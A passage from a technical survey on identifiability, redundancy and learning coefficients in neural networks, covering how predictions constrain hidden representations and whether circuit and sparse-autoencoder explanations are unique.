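Redundancy makes p much larger than one would expect. Suppose the teacher and student both have 784 inputs and one output, but the teacher has 10 hidden neurons and the student has 1,000, with 16 possible values per weight. To match the teacher, ten of the student's neurons have to copy the teacher's incoming weights and biases, which fixes 7,850 values. The student's output bias and 1,000 outgoing weights also have to be right, with the outgoing weights of the 990 spare neurons set to zero. The 777,150 incoming weights and biases of those spare neurons can then take any of their possible values.

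Only 8,851 of the student's 786,001 parameters therefore matter, so ln(1/p) is at most 8,851·ln 16 ≈ 24,540. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 246,000 examples are enough. Counting all the student's parameters would give 21.8 million examples. Doubling the student's width to 2,000 raises the 246,000 figure by only about 11%.

In deeper networks, extra width in the student requires more parameters to be zero, because every neuron that copies the teacher needs a zero weight from each spare neuron in the layer before. If each neuron also has a learned scale, setting a spare neuron's scale to zero switches it off completely. The number of zeros required then grows linearly with the student's width instead of with the product of the student's and the teacher's widths.

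The theorem depends on a narrow teacher. If the labels are random, a network that reproduces them typically needs many neurons, so p is tiny and the bound is vacuous. Redundancy can therefore distinguish real labels from random ones, which a covering number cannot do. It is hard to check whether real tasks have narrow teachers. For the ResNet50 image classifier, which has an error rate of 25% on ImageNet, Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that the bound would require a teacher one twentieth as wide, with about 159,000 parameters. Nobody has found such a network, and standard training might not find it even if it exists.

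Training on a particular data set can also reduce the effective number of parameters in a way that does not show up on arbitrary inputs. *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) studies the *batch functional dimension*, which is the rank of the matrix of output derivatives on a fixed batch of inputs.

In their experiments on handwritten digits, this rank fell during training, on both training and test images. The largest rank over all possible inputs stayed close to the parameter count, so the trained weights remain nearly identifiable from suitable inputs, even though many directions in weight space do not affect the network's outputs on the digits. The rank was higher for harder learning tasks, and could reach its maximum when the inputs were corrupted or highly random. This correlation does not establish that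 a low rank causes good generalization.

### Measuring the coefficient

For large networks, nobody can calculate the learning coefficient exactly, so researchers estimate the local learning coefficient at a trained solution. The usual method adds noise to gradient descent so that the parameters move randomly around the solution, and measures how much the loss rises. When each example's influence is reduced by a factor of ln n, the total loss over the n examples rises by about λ ln n on average. With 10,000 examples, a rise of 46 would give λ ≈ 5.

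Unlike ordinary measures of flatness, the coefficient does not depend on how we scale ReLU neurons, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) points out.

The estimates can be checked against a formula for linear networks. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) estimates the coefficient of W₂W₁x for different hidden-layer widths r and compares it with r(2d − r)/2, where d is the number of inputs and outputs. For d = 100 and r = 10, the formula gives 950. This is half of the 1,900 directions that remain when 100 redundant ones are subtracted from the network's 2,000 weights. The 100 are redundant because any invertible 10×10 matrix can pass between the layers.

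A sampling method that works on linear networks may not work on others. *From Global to Local* (2025), which tests such methods on deep linear networks, notes that these networks' coefficients always equal half the number of directions that matter locally. In other networks, half that number is only an upper bound, as in the cubic example, where the coefficient is 1/6.

The training method also affects the result. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports estimates for a small network with squared ReLU activations that had *grokked*, or begun to generalize long after fitting its training data. The optimizers SGD and AdamW found solutions that were equally flat along the degenerate direction under study, where the loss grew like the sixth power of distance, but the coefficients for the whole block of weights differed by a factor of thirty. Estimates converged for the whole network and for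 blocks, but not for single directions.

Researchers have also tracked the coefficient during training. Kurumadani cites work on transformers in which changes in the estimate marked stages of development, many of which coincided with interpretable changes in the model's internal computation. Such sampling takes a lot of compute. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) instead derives explicit estimates from the known symmetries of a graph attention model.

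### Accurate predictions from poorly known parameters

The degeneracy that helps prediction makes parameters harder to estimate. A *mixture of experts* illustrates this well. In such a model, a gate decides for each input how much weight to give to each of several subnetworks, the experts. Suppose that one expert always returns c and the other −c, and that the gate gives the first expert the weight g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−ux)). The output is then

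$$c\,g(x) - c\,\big(1-g(x)\big) = c\,\tanh(ux/2),$$

which is the earlier model with a = c and b = u/2. If the experts agree, so that c = 0, the gate parameter u has no effect and no amount of data can determine it.

Even when the experts differ slightly, separating the gate from the experts can take billions of examples. Let c = 0.1 and u = 0.2, again with noise variance 0.25 and inputs between −1 and 1. The function is then almost exactly 0.01x. With about 7,500 examples, the standard error of the slope is as large as the slope itself, and with a million it is about 9% of the slope. But c = 0.05 and u = 0.4 give nearly the same slope, and the two functions differ by less than 0.0001 everywhere. To tell the parameters apart, we have to measure the curvature of tanh, whose cubic term is only 0.000033x³. We need about ten billion examples to reduce the standard error of that coefficient to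 the size of the coefficient itself.

When the true function is zero, n examples generally restrict the product cu to about 1/√n, while c and u can both be as large as $n^{-1/4}$. So making the function ten times more accurate takes 100 times as much data, but moving the parameters ten times closer to an exact solution can take 10,000 times as much.

Gates that pick one expert at random instead of blending them have the same problem. Suppose the outputs come from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and we fit two experts with means δ and −δ, each chosen half the time. The average output is still 0, and the variance changes only by δ², so the relative entropy between the two distributions is about δ⁴/4. With 10,000 examples, we can hardly detect a δ of 0.14, although we could estimate the mean of a single expert to within 0.01.

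### From Bayesian learning to gradient training

Standard training returns one set of weights instead of averaging over the posterior. For regular models, this makes little difference when n is large. For singular models, according to Wei and Lau, the Bayesian error is λ/n, while the error of maximum likelihood is also proportional to 1/n but can have a much larger constant. Approximating the posterior doesn't necessarily preserve the Bayesian advantage. They point out that variational inference, a common approximation, can come close to its own optimum and still predict badly.

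The advantage also depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice intended to be neutral, is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the information matrix, so it is zero wherever that matrix is singular. According to Watanabe, the learning coefficient of a singular model under this prior is at least d/2, and the benefit of redundancy disappears. The benefit therefore comes from giving redundant parameters substantial weight, not from the set of functions the network can compute.

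Gradient descent has no explicit prior and doesn't explore a fiber evenly. Gradient flow preserves the difference between each ReLU neuron's squared incoming and outgoing weights, so training cannot move freely along the scaling directions. The volume around a solution may still affect how likely training is to reach it, but the Bayesian theorems do not establish this. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that it is unknown whether the link between the coefficient and generalization holds outside the Bayesian setting.

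Buzaglo and colleagues cite some direct evidence that the two kinds of learning generalize similarly. In experiments by Chiang and colleagues, networks with randomly drawn weights, kept only if they fitted all the training data, generalized as well as networks trained with SGD. But drawing random weights until a network fits is so slow that these experiments could use at most a few dozen training examples.

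## What can be read from weights and hidden activations

Statisticians care about identifiability because they have to estimate parameters they can't see. Someone who interprets a trained network usually has all the weights it runs on and can compute any hidden activation, so it isn't obvious why it should matter that different weights would give the same function.

We can use a uniqueness theorem to work out what every network with a certain behaviour must look like inside, including networks nobody has trained yet. Uniqueness would also let us infer a particular network's mechanism from its behaviour, but that is of little use to someone who can inspect the weights, since reading them from a file is much easier than reconstructing them from exact outputs.

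Uniqueness would also let us carry findings from one model to another. If model B were a reordered and rescaled copy of model A, anything we learned about a neuron in A would hold for its counterpart in B. However, independently trained models almost never compute exactly the same function, so theorems about fibers don't apply to them. We would need a result for models whose outputs are only similar, and whether one exists depends heavily on how we measure similarity.

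Even when we know a network's weights, some of what we read from them may depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. At the input (2, 1), the hidden neurons of the nine-parameter ReLU network output 3 and 7, so we might conclude that the second neuron matters more there. If we rescale the first neuron by 5, the outputs become 15 and 7, and by the same reasoning we would conclude that the first neuron matters more. Both networks carry out the same computation, so we can't tell from the size of an activation which neuron matters more to it. This argument requires only that the rescaled copy exists, not a uniqueness theorem.

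### Quantities that survive the standard symmetries

If we multiply each activation by its outgoing weight, we get contributions of 15 and −14 in both copies. Rescaling changes some other quantities and leaves the rest unchanged.

| | Original | First neuron rescaled by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron's outgoing weight | 5 | 1 |
| First neuron's activation at (2, 1) | 3 | 15 |
| Sharpness of the loss | 466 | 610 |
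| First neuron's contribution at (2, 1) | 15 | 15 |
| Line where the first neuron switches | x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 | x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 |
| Path product from x₂ through the first neuron | 10 | 10 |

Sharpness here is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the parameters. The loss is the squared error on a single example with input (2, 1) and target 2, which both copies fit perfectly. Rescaling by 100 instead of 5 would raise the sharpness to about 180,000.

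Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this effect to argue against the idea that flat minima explain generalization. They proved that a minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent copies that are arbitrarily sharp. Measuring flatness by the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low also fails, because rescaling extends that region without limit and makes its volume infinite at every minimum with nonzero weight matrices. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) still described the general problem as unsolved. The learning coefficient from the previous section avoids this problem.

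What a network's function determines about its weights depends on the architecture. In a tanh network, the function determines the size of a single weight but not its sign. Path products are determined in both tanh and ReLU networks. Zhao and colleagues note in their survey that batch normalization, which standardizes a neuron's input across a batch of examples, cancels any positive rescaling of the incoming weights. The overall size of those weights then has no effect on the function.

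A quantity that fails this test can still be informative about something other than the function. For example, if we round all the weights in a layer to multiples of a common step, the error depends on how we scaled the neurons.

Conversely, a quantity can be unchanged by the standard symmetries, reordering and rescaling neurons, without being determined by the function. In the one-input example of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, reordering and rescaling never move a bend to another layer, but the function doesn't determine which layer the bend comes from. The function determines every quantity that these symmetries leave unchanged only if the parameter is identifiable.

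In an attention head, the coordinates of queries and keys are much more arbitrary than those of ReLU neurons. Suppose a head compares the query (2, 1) with the key (3, 1), which gives a score of 2·3 + 1·1 = 7. One of the allowed changes to the weights turns these vectors into (3, 1) and (3, −2), and the score is still 3·3 + 1·(−2) = 7. The key's second coordinate is now negative, so its sign has no meaning by itself. The combined query-key matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ and the combined value-output matrix $W_O W_V$ stay the same under all the allowed changes. Shahverdi and colleagues use the combined query-key matrix as the parameter, which removes this symmetry.

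Even the combined matrices depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the whole stream of a transformer with RMSNorm changes their entries but not their singular values. Multiplying a head's query-key matrix by the embedding matrix on both sides gives a score for each pair of tokens, and the same rotation leaves these scores unchanged. For heads in later layers, the scores describe only the part of the stream that comes directly from the embeddings.

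### Models with equal predictions

Now consider two language models that give the same next-token probabilities for every text. They may have different architectures, so we can't match their weights, but we can compare their last hidden layers. A language model typically turns its final hidden vector h(x) into probabilities using one vector $u_y$, the *unembedding*, for each token y:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{h(x)\cdot u_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{h(x)\cdot u_{y'}}}.$$

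Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, give a short proof that the hidden vectors of the two models must be related by a linear map. The denominator cancels when we compare the probabilities of two tokens:

$$\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = h(x)\cdot(u_y - u_{y_0}).$$

Since the probabilities are equal, both models give the same value here. If the hidden vectors have M coordinates, we choose M tokens besides $y_0$ and write their differences $u_y - u_{y_0}$ as the rows of a matrix U, with U′ for the second model. Then $U h(x) = U' h'(x)$ for every text x. If U and U′ are invertible, it follows that

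$$h'(x) = U'^{-1}U\,h(x).$$

The matrix $U'^{-1}U$ is the same for all texts. If the models also add a bias to each token's score, the equation includes a constant vector, so the map is affine, as Lee and Kondor show.

Here is an example with three tokens and two-dimensional hidden vectors.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unembeddings | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) |
| Hidden vector for text 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
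| Hidden vector for text 2 | (0, 3) | (−3, 3) |
| Token scores for text 1 | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Token scores for text 2 | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Cosine between the hidden vectors | 0.45 | 0 |

The linear map takes $(h_1, h_2)$ to $(h_1 - h_2, h_2)$. Both models assign the three tokens probabilities of 9%, 67% and 24% after text 1. Yet the texts look somewhat similar in model A and unrelated in model B, so the predictions do not determine cosine similarity.

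The proof needs U and U′ to be invertible, so the tokens must satisfy the *diversity condition*. There must be at least M + 1 tokens, and the differences between their unembeddings must span all M dimensions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) also requires the hidden vectors to span the space, and then only one of the two models has to meet the diversity condition. GPT-2 should satisfy the diversity condition easily, since it has about 50,000 tokens and on the order of a thousand coordinates.

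A classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional last layer cannot meet the diversity condition. Ten classes give at most nine independent differences between class weight vectors, so the other 503 dimensions can take any values without affecting the predictions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and also allows the two models' hidden vectors to have different numbers of dimensions. It proves that two models with the same output probabilities still match up to an invertible linear map, but only after their hidden vectors are projected onto the directions that affect the predictions.

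Language models can contain linear patterns, such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, several patterns of this kind hold either in all models with the same next-token distribution or in none. Under those conditions, when we find such a pattern in one model, we learn something about its predictions and not just its coordinates.

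If two networks have the same architecture and identifiable parameters, and they compute the same function, then all their hidden layers are the same up to the standard symmetries. The result for final layers is weaker, but it also applies across different architectures. Nielsen and colleagues describe the corresponding question for earlier layers as open.

Roeder and colleagues compared GPT-2 models of four sizes on about 2,000 sentences. After aligning the models' hidden vectors with linear maps, they found much higher correlations in the last layer than in three earlier ones. This fits the theorem, although the four models don't make identical predictions. In smaller experiments with images, the alignment improved with more training, more data and wider networks.

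### Models with nearly equal predictions

Training usually minimizes a loss that differs only by a constant from the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the true distribution and the model, which is the average difference between their log-probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee that their final layers are nearly related by a linear map.

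In the construction, the unembeddings all have the same length ρ and point in different directions. Each hidden vector lies closest to the direction of the correct label, so the hidden vectors form one cluster per label. The second model has the same clusters in a different order, for instance with "truck" next to "horse" instead of next to "ship". As ρ grows, both models assign nearly all the probability to the correct label, so the probabilities of the other labels have little effect on the KL divergence between the models. Between ρ = 3 and ρ = 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The *mean canonical correlation*, which is 1 for linearly related vectors and 0 for uncorrelated ones, never rose above 0.001.

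KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens, but the geometry of the last layer depends on them. If a token has a probability of one in a million in one model and one in a billion in the other, it adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence. Its log-probabilities still differ by 6.9, and the hidden vectors or unembeddings must differ enough to produce that gap.

Nielsen and colleagues also found reordered clusters in practice. They trained an image classifier with two-dimensional hidden vectors twice on CIFAR-10. "Truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one run and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation was only 0.55, so models can perform equally well with different representations. The KL divergence between these two models was about 1.1, which is not small, so the example doesn't show whether models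 with nearly identical predictions can also have different representations.

A small difference between the token scores themselves is more informative. Let W and W′ be the matrices of all unembeddings, with one row per token, and let W′⁺ be the pseudoinverse of W′. If W′ has full column rank, then

$$h'(x) - W'^{+}W\,h(x) = W'^{+}\big(W'h'(x) - W h(x)\big).$$

The bracketed term on the right is the difference between the two models' scores. If its root-mean-square length is ε and the smallest singular value of W′ is σ, then after a linear map the hidden vectors agree to within ε/σ, as Lee and Kondor point out. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.2. With σ = 0.001, the scores barely respond to some directions in the hidden layer, and the bound rises to 100, which is probably too large to be useful.

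Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove similar bounds for the canonical correlation and for concepts that a linear classifier can read from the hidden vectors. They also ask whether KL divergence is enough if we rule out tiny probabilities. If every token has a probability of at least τ in both models, the mean squared difference between their scores (shifted to average zero for each text) is at most

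$$\frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}$$

times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 then guarantees only that the mean squared difference is below about 23,000, or more if τ is smaller.

The choice of measure matters for *distillation*, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher. On images of birds from 33 classes, Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to minimize KL divergence and others to minimize the absolute difference between their scores and the teacher's. A linear classifier could predict attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's last layer. On the KL students, it did only slightly better than chance, even though these students classified the birds better than the teacher did. On the other students, its accuracy was 17 percentage points lower than on the teacher.

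This is good evidence that accurate students can lose information in the teacher's last layer. It is weaker evidence about KL divergence itself, because the students trained to match scores also reached a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize it. The difference may therefore come partly from how easy each objective is to optimize. On CIFAR-100, matching scores raised the canonical correlation from 0.52 to about 0.76, while accuracy changed only from 48% to 49%.

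### Moving probes between models

A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a property from a network's hidden activations. If an invertible affine map takes one model's hidden vectors to another's, we can convert any linear probe on the first model into an exactly equivalent probe on the second by applying the inverse map before the probe. The converted probe generally depends on many coordinates, even if the original used only one.

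Lee and Kondor argue that this matters even when we study a single model, because a finding about the information in a layer shouldn't depend on the coordinates the model happens to use. They look for families of probes where any affine change of coordinates turns each probe into another member of the same family. Among continuous probes with finitely many adjustable coefficients, the only such families (apart from the zero function) consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree-one case.

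In a synthetic test with 64 coordinates, quadratic probes were fitted and the coordinates were then changed 20 times. The full quadratic probe, converted to the new coordinates, reproduced its original scores with an error of about 10⁻¹¹. A sparse probe restricted to the 50 terms chosen in the original coordinates did far worse than always predicting the average. Sparse probes can still be useful in layers where the coordinates have a meaning. In a ReLU layer, for example, the standard symmetries only reorder and rescale neurons, so a probe that uses three neurons still uses only three afterwards.

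Lee and Kondor also moved probes between real models. They trained 11 probes on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B and learned a map from another model's activations to Qwen's on the same texts, without labels from the other model. The table gives the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

| | Qwen-2.5-7B | Moved to Mistral-7B | Moved to a randomly initialized model |
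|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The exact theorem can't explain these results, because Qwen and Mistral don't make the same predictions. Some findings carry over anyway, but the result for jailbreaking is weak, so we have to check each finding.

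The method aligns only the directions that at least one of the probes uses. When Lee and Kondor left privacy violations out of a set of eight probes and then moved a separate probe for these violations to Mistral, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.93 when they aligned the full hidden vectors. They consider the lower score an advantage because it reveals that the set didn't cover the concept. But the probe from the full alignment was better at detecting privacy violations, so the restriction is mainly useful when there are no labels to check the result.

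### Symmetric behaviour and symmetric layers

Parameter uniqueness can reveal a network's internals if its behaviour has a known symmetry. Suppose a tanh network with two inputs and two hidden neurons meets Sussmann's conditions, and its output never changes when we swap the inputs. We look at one neuron and find incoming weights 1 and 2, bias −1 and outgoing weight 5. Without looking at the other neuron, we can conclude that the network computes

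$$f(x_1,x_2) = 5\tanh(x_1+2x_2-1) + 5\tanh(2x_1+x_2-1) + d.$$

Swapping the incoming weights of every neuron gives a network that computes f(x₂, x₁), which is the same function. By Sussmann's theorem, this network is a reordered and sign-flipped copy of the original. It contains a neuron with incoming weights 2 and 1, so the original must also contain a neuron with those incoming weights and the same bias and outgoing weight, up to a flip of all their signs together.

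Shahverdi and colleagues extend this reasoning to deep networks. A function is *equivariant* if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way, so that f(gx) = g f(x) for every transformation g in some group. For example, a network that outlines objects in an image should return mirrored outlines for a mirrored image. They prove that if an identifiable network computes an equivariant function, each of its layers is equivariant too.

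To prove it, we build a second network that applies g before the first layer and undoes it after the last. It computes $g^{-1}f(gx)$, which equals f(x). If g acts linearly, we can absorb it into the weights of the first and last layers and leave those in between unchanged. Both networks then have the same architecture and compute the same function, so identifiability gives a symmetry $k_\ell$ for each hidden layer that turns one network into the other. For a tanh network, $k_\ell$ reorders neurons and flips signs. Writing $F_\ell$ for the function that layer ℓ computes, we get

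$$F_1(gx) = k_1F_1(x), \qquad F_\ell(k_{\ell-1}a) = k_\ell F_\ell(a).$$

Mirroring the image therefore only reorders the first layer's activations and flips some of their signs, and the activations in each later layer undergo the same kind of change. Because each $k_\ell$ is unique, applying two transformations in a row combines the corresponding changes in every hidden layer.

Unused neurons can make a hidden layer asymmetric even when the network's function is symmetric. The function −2σ(x₁ + x₂) doesn't change when we swap the inputs, but the network may contain another neuron with incoming weights 2 and 3 and outgoing weight 0. That neuron responds differently after the swap. We can set its incoming weights to zero without changing the function, and then the theorem applies. For ReLU networks, the theorem covers only parameters that are identifiable, possibly after removing unused neurons,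 and it doesn't cover skip connections. It also assumes exact equivariance, which trained networks rarely achieve.

Shahverdi and colleagues tested whether the pattern appears anyway. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 images with a penalty that encouraged the output to respond correctly to mirroring but put no direct constraint on the layers. When the first layer used tanh, most of its neurons either had symmetric or antisymmetric weights or were matched by another neuron with mirrored weights, sometimes with the sign reversed.

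With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, many neurons instead formed pairs with opposite weights. Because GELU satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, such a pair can pass a signal on linearly, and the first layer no longer needs mirrored neurons. To measure the effect, Shahverdi and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations for an input to those for its mirrored version. The table gives the map's median relative error in networks trained to reproduce their input.

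| | Tanh | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| After the first activation | 0.029 | 0.40 |
| After the next linear layer | 0.022 | 0.11 |

The symmetry is much clearer in the GELU network after the second set of weights, which can combine the pairs. Someone who searched only the first layer's activations could easily have missed it.

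## Whether mechanistic explanations are unique

Someone who can read every weight in a network still has to explain in simpler terms what the network does with them. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the search for such explanations, which pair an algorithm with its place in the network. The same weights can fit several explanations, as a network with four hidden neurons illustrates:

$$f(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y-x).$$

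Suppose each input is 0 or 1, and we read an output above 0.5 as "true". The network then computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is 1.

| Input | Hidden activations | Output | Neurons 1 and 2 alone | Neurons 3 and 4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

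If we look only at neurons 1 and 2, the network seems to compute whether at least one input is 1 but not both. If we look only at neurons 3 and 4, it seems to compute whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. Either pair gives the right answer for all four combinations of inputs.

### Circuits and interchange interventions

A *circuit* is a part of the network that contains at least one path from the inputs to the output. To test a circuit, we can remove everything else and measure the *circuit error*, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. Both pairs of neurons have a circuit error of zero.

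A stricter test checks whether the algorithm's intermediate steps match what happens inside the network. In an *interchange intervention*, we run the network on a source input and record the activation of a neuron or group of neurons. We then run the network on a base input, but replace that activation with the recorded one. We do the same with the corresponding variable in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. If they agree for every pair of base and source inputs, the network and the algorithm are *causally aligned* for that variable.

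Suppose neuron 1 represents "at least one input is 1". We take (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source. In the algorithm, the variable changes from true to false, so the answer becomes false. In the circuit made of neurons 1 and 2, the output falls from 1 to 0, which we also read as false. But in the full network, neuron 3 is still on and the output is 1, which we read as true. The test for neuron 1 therefore fails on this pair, and it succeeds on only 14 of the 16 pairs. The explanation based on neurons 3 and 4 also fails in the full network, because neurons 1 and 2 also support the answer.

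### Counting every explanation

Interchange interventions rule out both explanations in this example, but they don't generally leave just one. Méloux and colleagues showed this with networks small enough to check every circuit. Their main example is an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran each of its circuits as a separate network and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they listed, layer by layer, every way to interpret the neurons as logic gates that was consistent with their activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

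They also started from the algorithm and searched for its place in the network. They wrote two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate values. Both formulas passed the interchange test perfectly, in 159 placements in total.

In a second XOR network of the same size, they found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. Four of the 56 XOR formulas they considered passed the interchange test.

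Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one of the 59 circuits. They divide each neuron's activations into "true" and "false" at a cut-off. With a cut-off of −0.003, one first-layer neuron is a NAND gate, which is true unless both inputs are 1. With a cut-off of 0.321, the same neuron is a NOR gate, which is true only if both inputs are 0. In half of the interpretations, this neuron is NAND and the other first-layer neuron is NOR, and in the other half the gates are swapped.

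Some of the 24 interpretations differ much less. The first two have different output gates, but their outputs differ only for a combination of values that never occurs without an intervention. The totals therefore overstate the number of substantially different explanations, although the difference between NAND and NOR is real.

Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of two to five neurons to compute single logic gates. As the layers widened, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements of aligned algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an aligned algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

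Networks that computed several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decrease levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Causal alignment without limits

The result of the interchange test also depends on how we look for the algorithm's variables. A variable need not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers often change a layer's coordinates with an invertible (usually linear) map, swap some of the new coordinates, and convert back.

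In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction we can align any network with any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions. One is that every input produces different hidden activations. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself.

They confirmed this with untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a book to" with the right name. The models could not do the task, yet their activations passed the interchange test with 100% accuracy.

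Simpler maps became sufficient as the models trained, so the complexity of the map is informative about the network. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy. Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem if networks store information linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite increasing evidence that some information is stored nonlinearly.

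### Circuits in language models

Large models have too many circuits to enumerate. Researchers instead estimate how important each connection is by replacing its activation with the one from an altered prompt and measuring how much the output changes. They average the results over many prompts and keep the most important connections. Faster methods approximate these changes with gradients.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much the resulting circuits vary. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks, redrawing the set of prompts 100 times. The average overlap between two circuits (the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one) was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their connections.

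The choice of method also mattered. When the instruction-tuned Llama model had to complete a range of years with a later year, six of the seven settings tested gave circuits that were wrong on about 20% of prompts. Yet the overlap of these six circuits with a representative circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1, so circuits with nearly the same error can have very different connections. On the name-completion task, the overlap fell as low as 0.071, but those circuits were wrong on about 70% of prompts, so they were poor explanations anyway.

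Instability does not prove that the explanation is non-unique, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. Some of it comes from small samples or crude approximations, and better methods could reduce it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) presents such a method. The usual approach multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient between the altered and the original prompt. The new method divides the path between the prompts into steps and weights each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step. Its circuits were at least as stable across samples as those from the usual approach, and often more stable.

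Even with a better method, circuits vary between differently worded prompts. Wu and colleagues computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups had almost no connections in common. The model apparently performs the task in different ways depending on the wording, so no single small circuit explains the whole task. This is a different problem from the one in the XOR networks, because each circuit could still be the only correct explanation for its own prompt.

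The bootstrap study by Méloux and colleagues found a fairly high overlap of 0.799 between circuits for paraphrased prompts, but it averaged over many prompts before choosing each circuit and did not paraphrase the verb-agreement task.

### Features that change with the random seed

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes circuits of neurons hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to write a model's activation vectors as sums of a few simpler parts:

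$$a \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Here a is the activation vector, b is a constant vector, and the directions $d_i$, called *features*, form a *dictionary* that can contain thousands of entries. Only a few of the strengths $z_i$ are nonzero for any one activation vector. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept that the model uses.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether the dictionary depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order. An autoencoder has one weight vector for detecting each feature and another for adding it to the sum. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of each pair one to one, once with each kind of vector, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity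 of at least 0.7.

The autoencoders shared 42% of their features when trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, and 30% when trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 each. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries overlapped less than smaller ones. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, overlapped less than ReLU autoencoders with a penalty on feature strength. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

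Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that unstable features have little individual effect on reconstruction or prediction, but lie in low-dimensional subspaces that reappear across seeds. Two autoencoders may learn the same plane but different directions within it, much as we could rotate the two squares in the quadratic p₁ without changing their sum.

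### When a dictionary is unique

Even if we know the dictionary, the strengths may not be unique. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. We can write the activation (1, 1) as the sum of the first two, or as √2 times the third. If we allow only one direction per activation, only the second option works.

More generally, suppose each activation uses at most k features and we find two sets of strengths, z and z′, for the same activation. Write D for the matrix whose columns are the features. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. The strengths are therefore unique if there is a number γ > 0 such that

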